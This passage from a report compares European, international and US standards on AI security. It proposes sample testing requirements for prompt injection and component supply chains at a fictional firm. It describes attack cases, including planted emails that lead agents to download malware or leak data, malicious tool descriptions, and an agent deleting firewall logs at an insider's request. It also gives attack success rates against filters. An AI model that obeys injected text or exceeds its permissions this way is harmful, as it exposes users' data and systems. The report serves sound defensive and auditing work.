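| Model poisoning | The same five parts | Poisoning resistance testing |
| Adversarial attacks or evasion | The same five parts | Adversarial testing |
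| Confidentiality attacks | The same five parts | Confidentiality testing |
| Model flaws | The same five parts | Model or algorithm exploitation testing |
| Threats related to generative AI | One undivided clause of about a page | None |

An assessor who planned the work from the headings would have an obvious place for corrupted training data but not for a planted CV. The text under a heading may require more than the heading suggests, though, and an assessor could include prompt injection under "Composite and red-team testing". (Red-teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses.)

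Some of the draft's other definitions would affect how a company classifies attacks. An adversarial example involves "a small perturbation", which excludes an email that the attacker wrote from scratch. The definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, which, read literally, includes prompt injection. Data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use, so the draft would class the altered delivery date in Brackwell's shared contract as data poisoning, whereas NIST's taxonomy treats it as indirect prompt injection. A company that reports under more than one scheme therefore has to describe what happened in plain words as well as record the class of attack.

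The draft's definition of a confidentiality attack gives training data, model parameters and system prompts as examples of what an attacker might extract. It doesn't mention a contract in the assistant's context, but it can be read to include one because "for instance" introduces the examples.

CEN-CENELEC leaves conventional cybersecurity out of the draft's scope, so a hijacked package like LiteLLM would fall under ordinary security standards, which the draft says still apply. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense for prompt injection, which no known method fully prevents, but an assessor will need to judge whether the justification is adequate.

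Companies can't yet rely on the draft. CEN's catalogue record, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 7 May 2026 as the start of the public enquiry and lists the draft as "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act. DIN's German edition, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was open for public comment until 15 July. The draft states that it may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard. A vendor that already advertises compliance is therefore promising very little. The committee could still give prompt injection the same five parts as the other threats, and its own test.

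The summary of the draft in Danish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar* also doesn't name prompt injection. It lists threats such as data poisoning, model manipulation, adversarial attacks and unauthorised interference. A company deciding whether to comment on prompt injection might not have realised that the draft covered it.

### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard covers AI systems in general, including generative AI. The Estonian edition's record, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation connected with it, so following the standard is voluntary and doesn't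 create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

A January 2026 notice on WiredGov, a site that republishes British government announcements, described the ETSI standard as tackling indirect prompt injection. The standard mentions it only once, in the introduction rather than in a requirement, as an example of how AI differs from traditional software. One requirement is that organisations "shall" analyse threats, and that this analysis "should" address AI-specific attacks "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". Model inversion means using a model's answers to work out sensitive information about its training data. All three attacks were already known from predictive AI, and none involves planting instructions.

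Several of the general requirements would still help Brackwell:

- Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs. This limits what a stranger gains from a successful email, whatever the attack is called.
- Systems must withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines as "specially crafted inputs" meant to cause errors or unintended outcomes. Both kinds of prompt injection fit that description.
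- If developers can't resolve a threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell the users. OpenAI has said that it doesn't expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved, so its customers should receive such a warning.

The supply chain requirements are more specific. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they supply and document where they obtained public training data and how they used it. If Brackwell uses a poorly documented model, it has to justify the choice in writing and put other controls in place. It also has to rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use, so it couldn't rely only on the contractor's test results for the ranking model.

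Developers must test every system before releasing it, and operators must test it again before deployment. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills. But the testing requirements do not name any attacks, so a vendor could test for data poisoning and membership inference and produce a genuine report without testing how the assistant handles a malicious email.

ETSI assigns each requirement to one or more roles. Developers create or adapt AI models or systems, and system operators deploy them. The main model's supplier and the contractor are both developers. Brackwell is a system operator and also a developer, because it built the assistant. The mail vendor is harder to place because its tool isn't an AI model and arguably isn't an AI system. If the vendor has no role, the standard affects it only through Brackwell, which must assess the risks of external components and check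 its suppliers. Brackwell would then be responsible for a malicious tool description even though it can't see the vendor's code.

The British government plans to update its AI security code to match EN 304 223, according to WiredGov. The updated code could have the same gap unless the government adds prompt injection to the requirements.

### ISO/IEC 27090 and OWASP's lists

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, on 14 October 2026. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each describing the attack, its consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. The threats include prompt injection, data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and model theft. An annex maps the attacks to life cycle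 stages and to the assets they affect.

ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance rather than requirements, so if a vendor tells Brackwell that it "complies", Brackwell should ask which advice the vendor followed and what it tested. ISO27001security criticises the standard for largely ignoring insiders, such as the employee who attacks Brackwell's assistant from his own account.

OWASP names more of the attacks that matter to Brackwell. Its 2025 list of the top ten risks for language model applications puts prompt injection first and describes direct and indirect kinds. It has separate entries for supply chain weaknesses and for data and model poisoning. The 2026 list for agents adds hijacked goals, tool misuse, and poisoning of an agent's memory. Both lists are voluntary, so neither creates a duty to test, but a buyer can cite an entry in a contract.

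The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend using OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques, to model threats to agents. But they warn that OWASP's 2025 list and ATLAS focus on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents.

### NIST's taxonomy, overlays and work on agents

NIST's taxonomy has the most detailed classification of attacks among these documents, but following it is voluntary. It is a reference work meant to give other standards and practice guides a common language, and NIST plans to update it every year.

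Even NIST's announcement of the 2025 edition doesn't mention prompt injection, although the taxonomy has a code for it. The announcement summarises the attacks on generative AI as evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse. Someone who copied that sentence into a contract would leave out the attack Brackwell most needs its vendors to test for.

NIST is also developing control overlays, which could turn such terms into practical requirements. An overlay adapts selected controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls with supplementary guidance. The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers.

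The only outline on the project's page is for predictive AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* shows that NIST released it as a discussion draft in January 2026, and that the other four were still proposals on 20 October. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Brackwell could use the outline for its ranking model, but has nothing comparable for the assistant.

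NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February 2026, is at an earlier stage. It comes from CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the hijacking experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects the initiative to cover security controls, agents' identities and permissions, how agents work together, and testing. Pillsbury adds that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence what buyers and regulators expect.

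CAISI had already asked the public for information on securing agents. CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* reports that the request, published on 12 January, named indirect prompt injection and data poisoning as risks. CAISI limited its questions to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. According to MeriTalk, CAISI didn't want general information about chatbots, or about retrieval systems that don't act autonomously.

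That limit matters because an assistant can leak data without being able to send email, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. If NIST keeps the limit in its standards for agents, they could exclude such assistants. The generative AI overlay might cover them, but it doesn't exist yet.

### The 2026 government guidance on agents

The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners addresses Brackwell's situation most directly. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The guidance includes an example of a phishing email that leads an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware. It also describes how a web search can bring an indirect prompt injection into an agent's context.

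The direct attack appears in a scenario about an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group, which makes this a serious attack by the privilege test.

The guidance also covers tools in more detail than ETSI does. The agencies warn that attackers may publish malicious tools under legitimate or similar names, and that tools can send instructions back to the model. They report that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so they recommend a standard format that avoids persuasive language. They also recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and checking it regularly.

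Another recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that reads confidential contracts and sends mail without approval doesn't meet that condition. To follow this advice, Brackwell would have to remove the assistant's access to contracts or give up the project, and better filters wouldn't be enough.

The agencies recommend red-teaming agents before deployment and testing them regularly afterwards, but nobody has to do so. They also warn that existing test methods may be sensitive to small changes in wording and may only partly reflect real use.

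### The documents compared

The table separates documents that name an attack from those that cover it only in general terms.

| Document | Status | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Data and model poisoning | Tools | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not named, and doubtful for authorised users | Not named, but within the general duty | Both named | Not named | A general duty in Article 9 |
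| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282 | Draft, voluntary | Defined | Defined | Both named, with detailed measures | No separate heading | Required, with no heading for injection |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Covered in general terms | Named only in the introduction | Data poisoning named | Covered as external components | Required, with no attacks named |
| ISO/IEC 27090, as described by ISO27001security | Published guidance | Prompt injection named | No separate entry mentioned | Both named | Not mentioned | Advice on detection |
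| NIST taxonomy | Published, voluntary | Named | Named | Both named | Discussed with agents | No duty |
| NIST overlays | Outline for predictive AI only | No draft for generative AI | No draft for generative AI | No draft for generative AI | No draft for agents | No draft for agents |
| NIST agent initiative | Early work, voluntary | No standard yet | Named in the request for information | Data poisoning named in the request | Among the topics in the request | Planned topic |
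| OWASP lists | Published, voluntary | Named | Named | Both named | Named in the list for agents | No duty |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Published guidance | Named, with a scenario | Named | Data poisoning named | Detailed advice | Recommended |

None of the nine documents is a binding rule that names both kinds of injection and requires a test for them. The AI Act is binding but doesn't name them, and the documents that most clearly name them don't require anyone to test. The draft European standard could come closest if the committee adds an injection test and the Commission then accepts the draft as a harmonised standard.

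### Do named attacks make a rule age faster?

Some rule-makers prefer technology-neutral wording because they can't rewrite a law each time researchers find a new attack. A rule that limits an assistant's permissions works against planted emails, backdoors and malicious tools, and will probably work against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, since AI systems are still software running on networks. They also name the attacks, so general rules and specific names can be used together.

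Terms for these attacks also change quickly. NIST renamed and narrowed one of the attack goals in its taxonomy between two editions. After the executive order, even the term "artificial intelligence" is out of date in new US government documents.

A standard can also name an attack but define it too narrowly. The draft European standard defines both kinds of prompt injection in terms of instructions. The refund fraud that Zhang and colleagues studied can work without any instruction, so a vendor could defend against everything the definition covers and still pay a fraudulent refund. And if assessors test only the attacks a standard names, adding prompt injection to the list still leaves the next new attack untested.

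A law or standard can meet these objections by requiring companies to test for the attacks on a separate list. Experts could update the list without a new law, and the duty to test would stay the same.

EN 304 223 shows how this can go wrong. It cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, even though the 2025 edition had been out for almost nine months when ETSI adopted the standard. Under ETSI's rules, an undated reference always means the latest edition, but this one is dated, so it doesn't update. The taxonomy is also only an informative reference, so companies can conform to the standard without following it.

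An undated, mandatory reference would fix both problems, but a vendor's duties would then change whenever the list did, perhaps between testing and release, so vendors would need a fixed period to adapt. European legislators might also be reluctant to let an American agency decide what a European company must test. They could appoint a European body to keep the list, but it would have to work faster than the usual standards process. ISO/IEC began work on 27090 in 2022, the year Willison named prompt injection, and published it four years later. NIST plans annual updates, which would suit the purpose better.

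The case for neutral wording that doesn't name specific attacks is strongest for rules about design, since a mail tool that refuses to send to unknown recipients will do so however the attacker took control. The case is much weaker for rules about testing, because someone has to choose which test emails to send to the assistant, and an assessor can't fail a vendor for leaving out an attack that the standard didn't require.

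## Writing and auditing a requirement

Brackwell can put the missing test into its own security policy and contracts without waiting for a standards body, and an auditor can check the assistant against that text. The two sample requirements here are for a fictional company and don't come from any standard. Another company would need different sources, outcomes and numbers.

### A requirement on indirect injection

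Nobody can test a requirement such as "The system shall be robust to prompt injection." A vendor could claim to meet it after blocking one published attack, and an auditor could use it to fail every product on the market. ETSI's requirement that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks" leaves an assessor with much the same problem. A usable requirement has to resolve in advance the likely disputes between vendors and auditors over what counts as meeting it.

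**Sample requirement A (illustration)**

1. **Sources.** This requirement covers text in emails and attachments, web pages, shared documents that outsiders can edit, tool descriptions and tool results.
2. **Forbidden outcomes.** Whatever that text contains, the assistant shall not (a) send a message to an address that is not on the approved list, unless the employee has approved that message, or (b) deliver confidential text to anyone not entitled to read it, by any route, including links, images and web requests.
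3. **Attacker.** Testers shall assume that the attacker knows the system prompt, the tools and the defences, can rent the same main model, and can see whether each attempt works. He can't sign in as an employee or change Brackwell's software.
4. **Attempts.** For each outcome, testers shall run 300 campaigns of up to 20 attempts each. They shall draw the employee's request and the place for the attack at random from a written list, and shall settle the attacking method beforehand on other tasks. The assistant passes if no campaign succeeds.
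5. **Design.** Ordinary software shall enforce outcome (a) on every route by which the assistant can send a message.
6. **Evidence.** The integrator shall supply the full test records, the code and settings that enforce item 5, and the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completes with its defences on.

Brackwell can check both outcomes by looking at where messages and web requests went, without having to decide whether the model "obeyed" anything. A leak counts even if the assistant tells Ines about it. A contract needs a criterion that is less open to dispute than the Gray Swan competition's check for concealment. That check used a pass mark of 7 out of 10, which Dziemian and colleagues based on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune on their own data.

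The attacker in item 3 knows more than a typical stranger. Ma and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew neither the defence nor the user's request and could observe only his successes. Brackwell should assume the attacker knows more than that, because system prompts leak and a defence that depends on secrecy may not work for long.

Requirement A doesn't cover false summaries or an altered delivery date. Those need a separate rule, such as taking contractual dates only from the signed contract.

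Brackwell can take some of its tests from OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025), which describes a repeatable way to test AI systems and includes separate tests for direct and indirect prompt injection. OWASP's *AI Security Verification Standard* is a catalogue of security requirements for developers and auditors. OWASP locks each version on release, so the requirements in a contract that cites version 1.0 won't change when OWASP revises the catalogue.

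### What 300 clean campaigns support

Suppose all 300 campaigns for one outcome fail. The success rate could still be above zero. If each campaign succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent campaigns all fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996.

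| Clean trials | 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work here, because an observed rate of zero gives a margin of zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes 3/n as very accurate when n is large. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have had more than 30 cases without seeing a particular complication.

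300 clean campaigns support a success rate below about 1%, because if the rate were 1% or more, a completely clean test would happen at most about 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%.

The pass mark is so strict that an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would fail the test 78% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would fail 26% of the time. Brackwell could allow one success and still support the 1% bound, but it would need to run 473 campaigns and choose that rule before seeing any results.

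The unit counted as a trial matters as much as the number. If each trial had been a single email, the same result of no successful attacks would be compatible with an 18% chance of at least one success in 20 emails. Counting each whole campaign as a trial avoids this problem but requires up to 12,000 runs for the two outcomes.

The trials also have to be independent. Sending one email 300 times in answer to the same request gives almost no evidence about other emails. Trials also aren't independent if the attacker learns from one campaign to the next, so item 4 has testers settle the method first. The attacker can still revise the attack within a campaign, but starts each one with the same knowledge.

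### Attacks outside the sample

The bound applies only to the attack method and list of requests tested, and real attackers don't draw from that list. A tester who saw PIGuard stop AgentDojo's standard attack 300 times could correctly have reported a success rate below 1% for that attack, even though rewritten versions got past the filter. More trials with the standard attack would have made this misleading figure look more precise without testing the rewritten versions.

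Calling a test "adaptive" in a report is also not enough to show that it was a strong one. Ma and colleagues compared several attacks on an agent protected by DataFilter, which removes injected instructions from text. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 12.6% of the time. The best of four earlier adaptive methods succeeded 5.7% of the time, while Ma and colleagues' own method reached 33.4% with the same number of runs against the target. An auditor who accepted any adaptive test could therefore have received a lower success rate than the fixed attack's.

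Item 5 needs a different kind of evidence. If the mail tool refuses every recipient who isn't on an approved list, the wording of a stranger's email makes no difference. A reviewer can establish that the tool always does this by reading the code and finding every route to the mail server, whereas even ten thousand clean runs wouldn't prove it. She should then try awkward cases directly on the tool, such as blind copies, automatic forwarding and an address that differs from an approved one by a single character. She also has to check who can add addresses to the list.

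Model-based tests can still find a route that the reviewer missed. But one leak through a forgotten route disproves the design claim, however small a percentage it represents. The same reasoning applies to more elaborate designs such as CaMeL. Ma and colleagues describe CaMeL as structurally immune to reworded injections when its policies are correctly specified, so an auditor of such a system should focus mostly on the policies.

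### A requirement on supplied components

The requirement "The system shall use only trusted components" has the same weakness as the first draft of the injection requirement. LiteLLM would have met it, since it was a trusted component until the morning of the attack.

**Sample requirement B (illustration)**

1. **Sources.** This requirement covers models, packages, tools and skills, and the descriptions, templates and scripts that come with them.
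2. **Forbidden outcome.** The production system shall not load a component, or place its description in the context, unless it matches an inventory entry that a named engineer has approved. The entry shall give the supplier, exact version, permissions and, for any file, its hash.
3. **Attacker.** Testers shall assume that the attacker can publish under the supplier's real name with its real credentials, and can change a hosted tool's description between connections.
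4. **Attempts.** Twice a year, testers shall try at least ten unapproved changes, including a different package under an old version number, a substituted model file and a new sentence in a tool description. The system shall reject all of them.
5. **Response.** Within four hours of learning that a component has been compromised, Brackwell shall be able to establish whether it ran the affected version, and when.
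6. **Evidence.** Brackwell shall keep the inventory, the record of approvals and the log of rejected changes.

The exercise checks that the software compares hashes for every kind of component, and a single accepted change reveals a gap that somebody has to close. Because hash comparison is deterministic, ten rejections are stronger evidence here than they would be in random trials, where the 95% upper bound on the acceptance rate would be 26%.

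Requirement B doesn't establish that an approved component is harmless. A ranking model with a backdoor would still match its inventory entry, and so would a hosted mail tool if its vendor had changed only the code behind it. Limits on permissions have to contain the harm such a model could do, and the mail vendor's contract should require notice of changes.

### Who has to do what

Four roles share the work. Each has to pass on information that the next can't obtain independently.

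| Role | At Brackwell | Duties | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The main model's developer, and the contractor for the ranking model | Train and test against injection, protect the training data, and offer fixed versions | To the integrator: test results with their units and set-up, known weaknesses, data sources, hashes of downloadable files, and planned changes |
| Tool supplier | The mail vendor | Check permissions in the tool's own code, and protect its releases | To the integrator: full descriptions, required permissions, where the data goes, its own suppliers, and planned changes |
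| Integrator | The team that built the assistant | Approve components, limit permissions, and test the whole system | To the deployer: the data-flow map, permissions, every test result, and uses that are not safe |
| Deployer | The managers who put the assistant into use | Decide who may use it and for what, maintain the approved list, watch the logs, and switch it off if necessary | To employees: the remaining risks and how to report a problem. To the other three: incidents that involve their part |

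The integrator is responsible for risks that arise only when tools are combined. For example, text in a calendar tool's description can cause data to leak through a legitimate mail tool, and neither supplier can see the other's product in the context.

ETSI's slightly different division includes data custodians, who control data access and integrity. At Brackwell, the custodian would be whoever decides which outside partners can edit a contract. This person needs to see the data-flow map, because someone who shares a document with a supplier may not realise that the supplier can then add text to the assistant's input.

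Some of these disclosures are only recommendations in the ETSI standard. Developers "should" share their test findings with operators, for instance, and "should" help them evaluate changes to a model, such as by offering early access. Brackwell would have to make each one a contractual duty. A large model developer may not negotiate with a wholesaler of catering equipment. If it won't, the integrator has to treat whatever the developer doesn't disclose as unknown and restrict the assistant accordingly.

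Brackwell is both the integrator and the deployer, so the handover between those roles happens inside one company and is easy to skip. Someone other than the lead engineer should accept the remaining risk in writing.

### What an auditor should ask for

| Evidence | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Data-flow map: every source of text in the context, and every route out | Pick a real request from the logs and trace it. Look for links, images, saved memories and web requests that the map leaves out |
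| Permission list: what the assistant and each tool can read and do | Compare it with the live account settings, and try an action that the list forbids |
| Component inventory | Compare it with what is running in production, including dependencies and current tool descriptions |
| Adaptive test report | Look for the attacker's knowledge, the unit of count, all failed and abandoned tests, results for each outcome, and performance on ordinary tasks |
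| Incident log | Plant a harmless test incident and see whether it appears, who notices and how soon |
| Record of retests | Match the date of every change to a model, tool, system prompt or setting with the date of the next test |

An empty incident log can mean that no incidents occurred or that nobody was monitoring for them, and the planted incident helps the auditor tell which. If human approval is one of the controls, the auditor should also ask for the results of simulated requests, since a screenshot of the approval button doesn't show whether the control works in practice.

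Retests matter because a small change can alter the results. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was safer here, but Brackwell can't assume that of other new models before testing them. On Kimi K2, 30% of the attacks worked with intermediate reasoning switched on and 35% with it off, so even a change of setting may call for a retest.

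ETSI's standard recommends a new security test after a "major" update but doesn't define the word. Brackwell could require the full 300 campaigns when the main model changes or a new tool adds a route out, and a quick run of fixed attacks when the system prompt changes. ETSI (2026) has since published TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuing assessment, arguing that one-time audits are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing.

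### How an audit can pass an unsafe system

The easiest mistake is to test only known attack texts, because the report can still look thorough. In an adaptive test, the tester revises attacks that fail, which leaves a record of drafts and revisions. If the tester can't produce that record, the auditor should assume that the attacks were fixed in advance and have someone independent write new ones.

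A supplier's score for a different system is also poor evidence. In the competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9% of the time when it called tools and 16.2% when it operated a computer through its screen. A score can help Brackwell choose a model, but it can't show that the assistant meets requirement A, because the supplier didn't test Brackwell's tools, permissions or requests.

During an audit, a tester can mistake the model's own resistance for the effect of a filter. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any filter added to that model would seem to work. If Brackwell later moved to a cheaper model, it might find that the filter had contributed nothing. The tester should repeat some attacks with the filter off.

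The choice of test requests can also hide a weakness. With PIGuard in place, the rewritten attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user gave exact instructions and 54.2% when the user asked the system to follow the instructions in a document, as Ines might with a supplier's checklist. A written list of only precise requests would leave out the kind on which attacks succeed more often.

Requirement A has a separate test for each outcome because a combined rate can hide one that is both likely and serious. In CAISI's experiments, running a malicious program was both.

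A vendor can also repeat a test until it comes out clean. With a true success rate of 1%, a set of 300 campaigns has about a 5% chance of producing no successes. Over 20 sets, the chance of at least one clean result is about 63%, and the vendor could hand over that one report without falsifying anything. If a test fails, the vendor should record it, make a specific change and test again with a new random sample.

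Requirement A also needs a minimum score for ordinary tasks, which Brackwell should set before the tests begin. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.
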